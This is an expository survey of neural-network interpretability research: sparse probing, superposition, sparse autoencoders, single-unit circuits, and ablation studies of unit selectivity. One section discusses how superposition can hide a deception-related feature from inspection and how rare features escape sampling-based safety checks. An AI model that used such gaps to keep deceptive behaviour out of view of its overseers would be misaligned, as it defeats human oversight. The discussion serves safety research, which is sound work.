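Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, started with more than 100 features and looked for units that could be used to detect them in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. Their method, sparse probing, trains a classifier to detect a feature using at most k units. If the classifier works well with k = 1, one unit is enough to detect the feature, but if it needs several units, the feature may be spread over them.

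Their best example of superposition is the phrase "social security", which the model processes as two tokens. Three units in the same layer respond to the phrase more than to either word in other phrases. Each also responds to many unrelated things, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the text they examined.

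To see why this works, suppose each of the three units has an activation of 1 on "social security" and 2 on some other phrase, a different one for each unit. No threshold on a single unit picks out "social security" alone. The sum of the three is 3 on "social security" and 2 on each of the other phrases, so a threshold of 2.5 on the sum picks it out. Phrases are also well suited to sharing units because only one two-word phrase can end at any position in a text, so two of them never occur together the way a cat and a dog can in a photograph.

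The sum shows that the information is present, but not that the model reads it this way. If a classifier needs several units, that doesn't prove superposition either. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a model might represent living female footballers with one unit for living people, one for women and one for football. A classifier would need all three, even though each unit represents only one feature.

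They found many early-layer units that respond to a wide variety of phrases. A short list of such a unit's strongest activations can be misleading. For one unit in the smallest model, 16 of the 20 strongest activations in ten billion tokens of text were on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe", yet the unit also responds to "prime factors" and many other phrases.

Middle layers had more units that seemed to have one meaning, such as French text or the programming language Go. Setting a French unit to zero in the smallest model increased the model's prediction error on French text by 8% on average, but barely affected other languages. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 units, the increase was only 0.2%.

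Gurnee and colleagues stress how hard it is to prove that a unit has only one meaning. By the usual accuracy measures, one unit detected the titles of scientific papers very well, but less than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to affect the score much. Researchers could easily miss a second meaning that was rarer still.

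### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse probing needs a labelled list of features to look for. A sparse autoencoder looks for features without one. Like the 2012 network with the cat neuron, it learns to rebuild its input under a sparsity penalty, but its input is the list of activations a from one layer of another network. It usually has many more features than the layer has units. In its basic form, it computes the features f and the rebuilt activations a′ as follows:

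f = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

a′ = Df + b

Each column of D is a direction of length 1, and f gives the amount of each direction present. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the sum of ‖a − a′‖² + λ Σ fⱼ over a large collection of inputs. The second term is a penalty that favours using few directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) justifies this penalty by arguing that superposition helps a network only if its features are rarely active, so directions that can rebuild each activation with only a few active at a time may be the network's own features.

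In the example with two units, the directions for cat, (1, 0), and dog, (0, 1), are enough to rebuild every photograph. Rebuilding a car, (1, 1), takes one unit of each, so Σ fⱼ is 2. If the autoencoder adds a third direction, (0.71, 0.71), it can rebuild the car with 1.41 of that direction alone. Because training penalizes a larger Σ fⱼ, it can lead the autoencoder to learn a direction for cars without any "car" labels. A photograph of a cat and a dog also gives (1, 1), so the autoencoder uses the car direction for it too, since it can't recover information that the layer has lost.

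In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a one-layer transformer and extracted more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 units. In its summary of the paper, Anthropic presented this as evidence that there are better units of analysis than individual neurons. Most research on features in language models over the next few years, including Anthropic's work on character counts, followed this approach.

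A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds the activations perfectly, and the remaining error can contain information that the model uses but nobody can interpret. Its features may also depend on the sparsity penalty. For example, if it has one feature for dogs and another for poodles, using both on a photograph of a poodle incurs a larger penalty than using the poodle feature alone, so training may leave the dog feature inactive on poodles. Researchers call this absorption. In a related problem, called splitting, one feature breaks into several narrower ones. On some practical tasks, methods that learn from labelled examples have often done better than sparse autoencoders.

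### The return to single units

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers gave up on single units partly because of an unfair comparison. A feed-forward layer computes the activations of its units, then multiplies them by a second set of weights to produce its output. Earlier work on circuits, the groups of components that carry out a task, compared autoencoder features with the coordinates of this output instead of with the unit activations, even though only the activations have a privileged basis.

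The team, from the research organisation Transluce and Stanford University, tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same kind of task that Lakretz and colleagues had used on an LSTM, making verbs agree with their subjects. They ranked the components by their estimated effect on the answer, kept the top ones and fixed the rest at their average activations. A circuit's faithfulness is

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

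where m measures how strongly the model favours the correct verb form over the wrong one. If m is 4 for the whole model, 0 with everything fixed at its average and 3.6 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.9. They also ablated the circuit and left the rest intact, which should bring the score close to 0.

Circuits made of units were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. A better way of estimating each component's effect closed the gap between units and autoencoder features. About 200 units were enough for almost perfect scores on both tests.

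Arora and colleagues then asked a version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 units. They chose 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state, but changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. For most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" unit could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

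The results show that single units are a good enough basis for tracing how a model does a particular task, without the extra computation and errors of an autoencoder, but not that each unit has one meaning. A unit that responds to both plural subjects and Korean text will look like a pure plural unit if the test contains only English sentences. Small circuits on narrow tasks are therefore compatible with a great deal of superposition. Two hundred units are also a lot for a person to make sense of, and the 23 in the Texas example were selected by hand.

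Another approach is to train models whose units are less mixed. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with the small transformers that closed Python strings and counted brackets. In the sparsest ones, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, which discourages the model from spreading a feature widely. For 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction error. The circuit for closing strings has nine connections.

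Even here, only some components of the string-closing circuit had a single meaning when the team checked them on all kinds of training text, and circuits for harder tasks had more mixing. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. In a post about the work, Gao and colleagues say the method is unlikely ever to produce the most capable models directly, but they hope to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3.

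Researchers also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one by training the two to translate their activations into each other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. This suggests that findings from a sparse model can carry over to an ordinary one, at least for a very simple task.

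*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication posted on LessWrong, reproduced the main results on language tasks such as matching pronouns. But it also gives four lines of evidence that cutting a model down to a small circuit can misrepresent how the full model works. The smallest circuit that can do a task may not be one the model uses in that form.

### What mixed units mean for safety checks

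Safety was a main reason Elhage and colleagues studied superposition. They wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate people, and thought that a complete list of its features would be a big step towards this. If every unit had one meaning, researchers could make the list by going through the units. With superposition, a feature may have no unit of its own and contribute only weakly to many units that seem to be about something else, so researchers could inspect those units one at a time and still miss a dangerous feature.

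Even a complete list of a model's features wouldn't show whether it deceives its users. *Toy Models of Superposition* points out that a model that understands the world should have some representation of deception, so finding such a feature is not in itself alarming. It would be more useful to show that the feature plays no part in certain circuits, such as those that determine what the model tells its users. This requires knowing how the features are connected as well as what they are.

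The paper considers training models without superposition, extracting the features after training, and combining the two. Penalising activity in the hidden layer removed superposition from the toy networks but increased their error. Elhage and colleagues expected this increase to be large in language models, which must store many facts that come up less than once in a million tokens. They thought mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their units for each input, might need superposition less.

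Rare features are also the hardest to find by sampling. If a unit has a second meaning that occurs once in a billion tokens, a sample of 300 million tokens has only about a one in four chance of containing it. Gurnee and colleagues used a sample of that size for one of their unit profiles. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even high-scoring explanations might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, and that its labelling method was far from being able to reveal dishonesty.

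Superposition may also make models easier to manipulate. When features overlap, an attacker can push one feature the wrong way by making many small changes to others. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues were reluctant to say how much of real networks' vulnerability this explains.

Gao and colleagues suggest the less ambitious goal of training a sparse model to match an ordinary one only on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusals. This would take far fewer resources than explaining the whole model, and they think it could support a case that a model is safe. But Elhage and colleagues had already objected to relying on such explanations, because features that are easy to separate on one range of inputs may overlap with others elsewhere. In their view, useful claims about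 a model's safety have to hold for all its inputs, including kinds it never saw in training.

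## Deleting units to test whether the selective ones matter

Knowing what a unit responds to is of limited use if the network hardly relies on that unit. The most direct test is to delete the unit and see what changes. When Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the sentiment neuron, they removed it only from a classifier's inputs. A year earlier, in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) had deleted units inside working image classifiers and found almost no connection between how selective a unit was and how much damage its deletion caused. In a DeepMind post, *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, Morcos and Barrett (2018) wrote that "cat neurons" were no more important than confusing ones.

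### Networks that break easily

The team studied three networks trained to classify images. One was a small network with two hidden layers for handwritten digits (MNIST), one was an 11-layer convolutional network for tiny colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), and one was a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes. They deleted units by fixing their activations at zero. In the convolutional networks, they deleted whole feature maps.

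The researchers deleted units one at a time to see how much worse the network did without each. They also deleted units cumulatively, in random order, and plotted the accuracy as it fell towards chance. A network that stays accurate until most of its units are gone has a large area under this curve. Deletion tests only the directions of single units, so they also added random noise to all the units at once, which disturbs the activations along other directions too.

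Networks that had memorised their training images were much more easily damaged by deleting units or adding noise. To force memorisation, Morcos and colleagues shuffled some or all of the labels, so that a picture of a ship might be labelled "frog". With all the labels shuffled, there is no pattern to learn, and the network can only store the answer for each picture. They therefore measured accuracy on the training images, where every network started near 100%. Networks trained with more shuffled labels generally lost accuracy after fewer deletions and at lower levels of noise. Morcos and colleagues had expected this, because storing thousands of unrelated answers should take up more of a network's capacity, making any given disturbance more likely to disrupt something the network needs.

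Shuffled labels are an extreme case, so the team also trained 200 networks on the ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The networks shared an architecture and differed only in their random starting weights, image order and learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst. Across all 200, however, the relationship was not smooth. The networks seemed to fall into separate groups, perhaps because training tends to end in one of a few kinds of solution.

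In another 192 networks with 96 different training settings, the area under the deletion curve had a rank correlation of 0.914 with accuracy on new images. The team could use this area to pick good settings without a separate test set. Among 48 settings at a time, the one with the largest area was among the five best in 83% of trials, but the very best in only 13%.

These results describe whole networks. They suggest that a network that does well on new images can usually lose a few units without much harm, but they don't show which deletions would do the most harm.

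### The selectivity index

To test whether selective units are more important, Morcos and colleagues used the class selectivity index that Gale and colleagues later applied to the Monarch butterfly unit. The index is (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂), where m₁ is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most and m₂ is its mean activation across all other classes.

A high index doesn't show that a unit has a single meaning. Suppose a unit's mean activation is 1 for cats, 1 for trucks and 0 for the other eight classes in CIFAR-10. Then m₁ is 1, and m₂ is 1/9, because one of the nine remaining classes activates the unit. The index is (1 − 1/9) / (1 + 1/9), or 0.8. With 1,000 classes, the same unit would score 0.998, and a unit equally active for 100 of the 1,000 would still score 0.82.

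A low index also doesn't show that a unit is hard to describe. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes. A unit that responds equally to all six and to nothing else would be a perfect animal detector, but its index would be only 0.29. Because the index undervalues units with information about several classes, Morcos and colleagues repeated the analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class in general. The results were similar.

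They then calculated the rank correlation between each unit's selectivity index and the increase in the network's error on new images when that unit was deleted. Rank correlation compares only the order of the units. It is 1 if ranking the units by selectivity gives the same order as ranking them by how much their deletion increases the error, and −1 if one order is the exact reverse of the other.

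In the digit network, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was 0.095, and deleting many of the highly selective units made hardly any difference. In the CIFAR-10 networks the correlation was −0.428, so the less selective units tended to matter more. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and selectivity and damage were unrelated in the later layers. In the ImageNet network, deleting selective feature maps did no more damage than deleting unselective ones.

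Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may harm a network, and that methods such as activation maximisation may mislead researchers by drawing attention to these units. They based the first suggestion partly on their finding that batch normalisation made networks more robust to deletion and units less selective. The correlations between selectivity and the effect of deletion don't support this suggestion on their own. If deleting a selective unit does less damage than deleting an unselective one, the selective unit is less useful, but it would be harmful only if the network improved without it.

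### Early and late layers mixed together

Comparing units from different layers can produce a misleading correlation. Suppose deleting three units in an early layer and three in a late layer has these effects:

| Layer | Selectivity of the three units | Accuracy lost when each is deleted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Late | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 1, 2, 3 |

Within each layer, the more selective units matter more, and the rank correlation between selectivity and importance is 1. Across all six units it is −0.54, because the late units are more selective but less important than the early ones. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

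In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) argue that something like this happened in the DeepMind study. They trained dozens of small networks for each setting, ranked the units by mutual information and by their own version of selectivity, and deleted them in order. When they ranked all of a network's units together, deleting the least informative ones often did more damage than deleting units at random. Most of those units were in the first layer, where they detected general patterns that every later layer needed. When they ranked each layer separately, deleting the informative and selective units generally did the most damage.

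This is probably only part of the explanation. The pattern was clear in networks that replace negative totals with zero, but weak in those with batch normalisation, which Morcos and colleagues used in their convolutional networks. When they looked at layers separately, they still found a negative correlation in the early layers and none in the later ones.

Early layers may be the wrong place to look for class selectivity, since units there mostly detect edges and colours that appear in every class. Amjad and colleagues cite a study that instead measured how selective units were for the orientation of edges. In that study, deleting the orientation-selective units in early layers did more damage than deleting the unselective ones.

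### A bed unit and 365 kinds of scene

Bolei Zhou, who had led the 2014 study of object detectors in scene networks, and three colleagues replied to the DeepMind team in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*. They agreed that deleting one unit hardly changes a network's overall accuracy, but thought overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure.

Their main example is a unit in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The photographs that activate it most show beds. Deleting it reduced overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but reduced accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15.

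Overall accuracy barely reflects such losses because it averages over all the classes. A 23-point loss in one of 365 equally common classes lowers overall accuracy by 23/365, or 0.06 points. The losses for youth hostels and bedrooms together account for 0.10 points, about half of the total. Even if deleting a unit reduced accuracy on one class from 100% to zero, that loss would lower overall accuracy by only 100/365, or 0.27 points.

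Other units gave similar results. Deleting one that responds to waterfalls reduced accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also affected accuracy on fountains and hot springs. No single deletion in the three layers shown reduced overall accuracy by as much as one point, but for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, deletion reduced accuracy on some class by more than 10 points.

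The reply is convincing for networks with hundreds of classes, but it explains less about the other two networks that Morcos and colleagues studied. With ten classes, a 23-point drop in accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which is easy to notice. Averaging therefore can't easily explain why selectivity and importance were almost unrelated on MNIST and negatively related on CIFAR-10.

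### Is the worst-hit class just bad luck?

The largest accuracy drop among 365 classes will probably be noticeable even if the deleted unit has no particular role in any of them. Zhou's team had 200 test images per class. Suppose deleting a unit randomly turns about five right answers into wrong ones in each class, and about five wrong answers into right ones. The net change in a class would then typically be about three images, or 1.6 points, in either direction, and the class with the largest drop would lose between four and five points. A loss of 23 points is far outside this range, but a loss of five could be due to chance.

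To control for this, the team deleted random directions. They rotated the layer's activations, as in the Network Dissection study, set one of the new coordinates to zero, and rotated everything back. For each random direction, they took the class whose accuracy fell most out of the 365, so a large drop was just as able to arise by chance. Deleting units still caused larger worst-class drops than deleting random directions, in both AlexNet and the newer ResNet-18. The two kinds of deletion had nearly the same effect on overall accuracy.

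The same paper compared the damage with class selectivity. Its correlations are easy to misread because the plots show drops in accuracy as negative numbers. If deleting a unit with a selectivity index of 0.5 lowers accuracy on a class by 5 points and deleting one with an index of 0.9 lowers it by 20, the plotted values are −5 and −20. The correlation is then negative, even though deleting the more selective unit does more damage.

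| Compared with class selectivity | Sign of the correlation in the paper | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Change in overall accuracy | Positive | More selective units cost less overall |
| Change in the worst-hit class | Negative | More selective units cost their worst-hit class more |

The result in the first row matches what Morcos and colleagues found, and the result in the second row is new. We would expect both if selective units help with a few classes and unselective units help a little with many.

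Selectivity also helps predict which class a unit's deletion will hurt most. The team trained a simple classifier on the units of three AlexNets and tested it on two others that had started from different random weights. The classifier predicted the correct class in 38.08% of cases when given a unit's selectivity for every class, and in 38.67% when given the overlap between the unit's activations and labelled concepts instead. Picking one of the 365 classes at random would be right about 0.3% of the time.

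Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, measured how independent each unit's activations were of the other units in its layer. They reported that interpretable units were more independent but not critical to the network's performance on new images. Gale and colleagues accepted that deleting the most selective units tends to hurt the matching classes most, but did not think this made the units object detectors. Their objection is fair, because a unit can contribute a lot to recognising bedrooms and still miss many beds.

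The pattern also appears in an audio model, where *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) found 22 neurons specific to both angry and happy speech. Deleting them reduced accuracy on those two emotions but changed it little on the others. Deleting randomly chosen neurons had smaller, scattered effects.

### Twenty units for a ski resort

If several units help with a class, deleting them together should do more damage than deleting any one. Zhou's team tested this with a greedy search, which deletes the unit whose removal most reduces accuracy on a chosen class, then the most damaging of the remaining units, and so on. On average, deleting five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points and deleting ten lowered it by more than 40, while deleting the same number of random units had almost no effect.

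A search that always picks the unit whose deletion does the most damage will partly reflect chance features of the images it uses. Bau and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2020 study by ranking the units on the training images and measuring the damage on separate ones. They deleted units from the last convolutional layer of their VGG network, which classifies the same 365 kinds of scene, and measured its balanced accuracy at distinguishing one class from all the others. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

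The four most important units for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table shows the effect of deleting these and other units.

| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts against everything else (%) | All 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| All but the 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0 | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
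| Only the 20 most important | 77.7 | 2.1 |
| Guessing | 50.0 | 0.3 |

Deleting four of the 512 units removes 17.4 of the 31.4 points by which the network's accuracy on ski resorts exceeds chance. Deleting the 20 most important units for that class leaves the network barely able to recognise ski resorts but almost as good as before at everything else. When only those 20 are kept, it recognises ski resorts nearly as well as before but can do little else. On average across the classes, deleting the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on it to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

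Bau and colleagues chose these units for the damage their deletion caused, not for their selectivity, so the experiment doesn't directly test whether selective units matter. It shows that the information the network uses to recognise each class is concentrated in a small part of the layer. In a separate analysis, units that ranked among the four most important for many classes were easier to interpret, matching labelled concepts more closely than units that were important to one class or none.

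This helps to explain the disagreement with Morcos and colleagues. A unit that detects snow can help identify ski resorts, glaciers and igloos, so its class selectivity is only moderate, even though "snow" describes it well. The 2018 paper explicitly measured class selectivity. The DeepMind post went further, concluding that interpretable neurons are no more important than confusing ones, which the experiments had not tested.

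Bau and colleagues also looked at adversarial attacks, which change an image imperceptibly to make a network misclassify it. One attack made the network classify a ski resort as a bedroom. It lowered the activations of units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, and raised those of units for beds, heads and sofas in places where the picture showed none of these. Across 1,000 attacked images, the units that changed most were the ones most important to the original class and the false one. This supports the deletion results with an experiment that removed no units.

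### Removing trees from generated pictures

A "tree" unit in a classifier responds to trees in a photograph, but one in an image generator is active before the picture exists, so it might help to produce the tree. Bau and colleagues tested this on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn from unlabelled photographs to turn a list of random numbers into a picture.

In one experiment, researchers ranked the units in one layer of a GAN that generates pictures of churches by how well they overlapped with trees in the finished pictures. Choosing units by what they match, rather than by how much damage their deletion causes, makes this a better test of interpretable units. Deleting the 20 units that best matched trees reduced the area covered by trees by 53.3% across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. The deleted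 units therefore help produce trees, as their names indicate, but almost half of the tree area remained, so other units must produce trees as well.

The team also switched on 20 "door" units by forcing them to a high activation. This added a door to a building, in a size and style that suited it. The same activations added nothing to a tree and almost nothing to the sky. A door unit's effect evidently depends on what the rest of the network is producing at that spot.

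A unit's activation can predict a feature of an image without the unit being necessary to produce that feature. In a GAN that generates pictures of kitchens, one unit's peak activation predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture will contain a large window. But the GAN often produces large windows while this unit is inactive, so deleting it could not prevent them all.

### Duplicates and combinations

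Deleting one unit at a time can be a poor guide to what each contributes, because a unit's importance depends on what the other units do. Amjad and colleagues describe two cases in which a unit's selectivity does not match its importance.

In the first case, two units are informative about the class and always have the same activation. Suppose both have an activation of 1 for bedrooms and 0 otherwise, and the next layer outputs "bedroom" if their sum is above 0.5. Deleting just one unit doesn't change the output, even though each has the highest possible selectivity, but deleting both leaves the network unable to recognise any bedroom.

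In the second, two units are each on for a random half of the images. An image belongs to class 1 if only one of the units is on, and to class 2 if both are on or both are off. Each unit is on for half of the images in each class, so its selectivity is 0. But deleting either one reduces the network to guessing, because the remaining unit alone carries no information about the class.

A network with many duplicate units would therefore produce results like those of Morcos and colleagues even if it relied heavily on selective units. Duplicates can arise from dropout, a common training method that switches off a random share of the units at each step, because copies can limit the effect of losing any one unit. Morcos and colleagues found that networks trained with dropout lost little accuracy on their training images until the share of deleted units exceeded the share switched off in training.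 Beyond that point, networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster than the others.

Testing larger components of recent networks one at a time can also understate their combined effect. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) studied an image classifier in which six blocks adjust their processing to suit the input. Preventing this adjustment in any one block lowered accuracy by at most 0.23 points, but preventing it in all six lowered accuracy by 1.14 points, which is 1.54 times the sum of the six separate losses.

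Testing every combination of units would solve the problem, but a layer of only 20 units has more than a million combinations. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) instead uses a sampling method based on the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing the proceeds of joint work. The method adds the units in many different orders and averages how much each one improves the result. With the two identical bedroom units, whichever is added first provides all the improvement and the other provides none, so each gets half the credit on average, whereas deleting them one at a time would give neither any credit.

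They applied it to a tiny network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network's average score was 337, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. One neuron came first in the Shapley ranking, even though deleting it alone had almost no effect. Cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection, although deleting the whole neuron removed this connection too. Presumably a neuron that sends the wrong signals can do more harm than one that sends none. In a handful of pairs, deleting the second neuron restored some of the performance lost by deleting the first.

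A deletion with a specific effect can also mislead researchers about what a unit does. Fakhar and Hilgetag recount a study in which Jonas and Kording simulated an old microprocessor, disabled its transistors one at a time and checked which games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but each performs a simple operation that any program might use, so none is dedicated to a particular game. Similarly, deleting the bed unit mostly hurts recognition of youth hostels and bedrooms, but the photographs that activate it suggest that "bed" is a better name for it than "youth hostel".

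Activations alone are also an unreliable guide to how much a unit contributes. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) used the same method to track each unit's contribution over time in a network that predicts a chaotic signal. One unit whose activation barely changed made a large contribution because later steps in the computation amplified its effect.

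### Choosing a value for a deleted unit

A deleted unit still has to output some number. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 9 and 11, and the next layer is tuned to a value around 10. Setting the activation to zero removes the small variation that carries information, but it also removes the constant 10, which may disrupt all later computation.

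Researchers therefore use several alternatives:

| Replacement | Value given to the unit |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
| Mean | Its average activation over many inputs |
| Resampled | Its activation on some other input |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage |

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) favors replacing a unit's activation with its mean or a resampled value, because this keeps the network closer to its normal state and removes only the information that varies between inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares these methods with the last method in the table.

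Morcos and colleagues tried fixing the activations of deleted units in their CIFAR-10 networks at zero and at their mean, and the mean did significantly more damage. Units that rarely respond may explain the difference. Suppose a unit has an activation of 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest. Fixing it at zero leaves its activation unchanged on nine images in ten, while fixing it at its mean of 1 changes its activation on every image, usually by a small amount. These small changes add up when hundreds of units are deleted. Amjad and colleagues also used zero, but in a few of their cases the mean did slightly less damage.

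*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found little difference between the two methods, but it replaced weights, not activations, with zero or their average. The average weight was already very close to zero, so the two replacements were nearly the same.

The choice of replacement value matters a great deal when researchers delete almost everything. *Through the Looking Glass*, a 2026 paper on transformers, kept only a small circuit and replaced all the other components. The model still made its original prediction in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 3% when they were resampled values. Zeros give the better score partly because they also remove components that normally make the predicted word less likely. A researcher who used only zeros could easily overestimate how much the circuit does by itself.

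### When other components seem to compensate

Components that push against an answer also complicate deleting a single unit. Researchers have repeatedly found that when they delete an important component of a language model, later components change and partly make up for the loss. This self-repair makes the deleted component look less important than it was.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses this effect to find backups. It deletes a chosen set of components, then measures how much more harmful it has become to delete each remaining one. A component that hardly matters in the intact model but matters a lot after the first deletion is a likely backup. The method then tests whether these candidates compensate for the deleted components.

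Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like repair after a deletion is behavior that was already present before it. Suppose unit A adds 5 to the score of the correct answer, and a later unit B subtracts 40% of whatever A adds, which is 2, so together they add 3. When a researcher deletes A, B has nothing to subtract. Its contribution rises from −2 to 0, and the score falls by 3 instead of 5. This looks like repair, but B is following the same rule as before.

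To tell the two explanations apart, the team gave four language models true statements and false versions that differed only in the asserted fact, and asked whether each was true. In each model, one or two units carried more than half of the signal that separated the two answers. Rather than simply deleting these units, the researchers set them to a series of values between their activation on a statement and on its opposite, and measured how later components responded. A later component's contribution should stay flat at first and then rise if it switched on only when the signal failed, but change in a straight line if it was opposing the signal all along.

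Most responses were close to straight lines. Of the 81 later directions tested, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three values predicted the response at values in between with a median error of 9% of the range.

The team's scale also shows what zero and the mean do to a unit. A dose λ of 1 means that the unit has its normal activation, 0 means that it carries no information about the answer, and −1 means that it has the activation belonging to the opposite answer. Fixing the unit at a value v gives

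λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint between the unit's activations on the statement and on its opposite, and Δ is the second activation minus the first.

Suppose a unit's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false version, so m is 4. For the true statement, Δ is −4, and fixing the unit at zero gives a dose of −2. This replaces the signal for "true" with a signal for "false" twice as strong as the one the false statement produces, rather than just removing it. For the false statement, Δ is 4 and the dose is 2, so the "deletion" doubles the correct signal. Fixing the unit at 4 would give a dose of 0 in both cases.

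If 4 is also the unit's mean over the whole dataset, replacing the activation with the mean works perfectly for this pair. But if a true statement has an activation of 7 and its false version has 6, using the mean gives a dose of −5. In general, deleting a unit in the usual way gives each input a different dose, and the researcher doesn't choose any of them.

Ahmad and colleagues tested only one task, reading the answer at a single token, and they selected the later components because their weights favoured or suppressed words such as "true" and "false". They also found that the effect is no longer linear once the dose goes well past −1, and setting a unit to zero can easily amount to a dose that far out. Their results don't rule out backups that switch on only after damage elsewhere. But measuring the effect at several values can distinguish such a backup from a component that was pushing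 the other way all along, which a single deletion can't do.

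## Training networks to have more or fewer selective units

Ablation can't show whether a network needs to learn selective units, because researchers delete the units only after training. If accuracy falls when they delete a cat unit, the later layers may depend on it only because it was there during training, and a network trained without one might have recognised cats just as well. If accuracy doesn't fall, the network may have duplicates of the unit. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) instead changed the training so that networks developed more or less selectivity than they normally would.

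### Adding selectivity to the loss

An image classifier normally trains by minimising the cross-entropy, a loss that is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. Leavitt and Morcos added a second term:

loss = −Σ y_c log(ŷ_c) − α μ_SI

The sum runs over the classes c. For each image, y_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_c is the network's predicted probability for class c. The new quantity, μ_SI, is the network's average class selectivity, based on the same index as in the DeepMind deletion study. Leavitt and Morcos averaged the index over the units in each layer and then over the layers, so that layers with many units would not dominate the average. They left out the output layer because its units have to be class-selective.

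The researchers set α before training. A negative α makes selectivity add to the loss, so training reduces selectivity, and a positive α does the opposite. With α = −1, for example, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 reduces the second term by 0.13, so the total loss falls as long as the cross-entropy rises by less than 0.13.

### How much selectivity the networks could lose

Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each setting, with different random starting weights. The images came from CIFAR-10 and from Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of 64 × 64 pixel images. If a unit's index is s, its mean activation for its preferred class is (1 + s)/(1 − s) times its mean for the other classes. The third column gives this ratio.

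| Network and images | Average selectivity | Preferred class compared with the rest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 (ordinary training) | 2.1 times | 51.6% |
| | 0.22 | 1.6 times | 53.6% |
| | 0.12 | 1.3 times | No significant change from ordinary training |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 (ordinary training) | 1.6 times | – |
| | About 0.09 | 1.2 times | No loss |
| | About 0.01 | 1.02 times | About 2 points lower |
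| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 (ordinary training) | 2.1 times | – |
| | About 0.07 | 1.15 times | 0.5 points lower |
| | 0.03 | 1.06 times | About 1 point lower |

All three networks could lose most of their class selectivity with little or no loss of accuracy, and on Tiny ImageNet a moderate reduction improved accuracy by two percentage points. The ratios also show that a typical unit was not very selective for any one class to begin with, although an average can hide a few very selective units.

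Raising selectivity hurt accuracy much more than lowering it did. Even the smallest positive weight tested, α = 0.1, significantly lowered accuracy in ResNet18 and VGG16, and at α = 5 ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25%. In ResNet20, the reward for selectivity also left some units permanently at zero. Leavitt and Morcos suspected that these dead units caused the drop in accuracy, but accuracy still fell when they used an activation function that prevents dead units.

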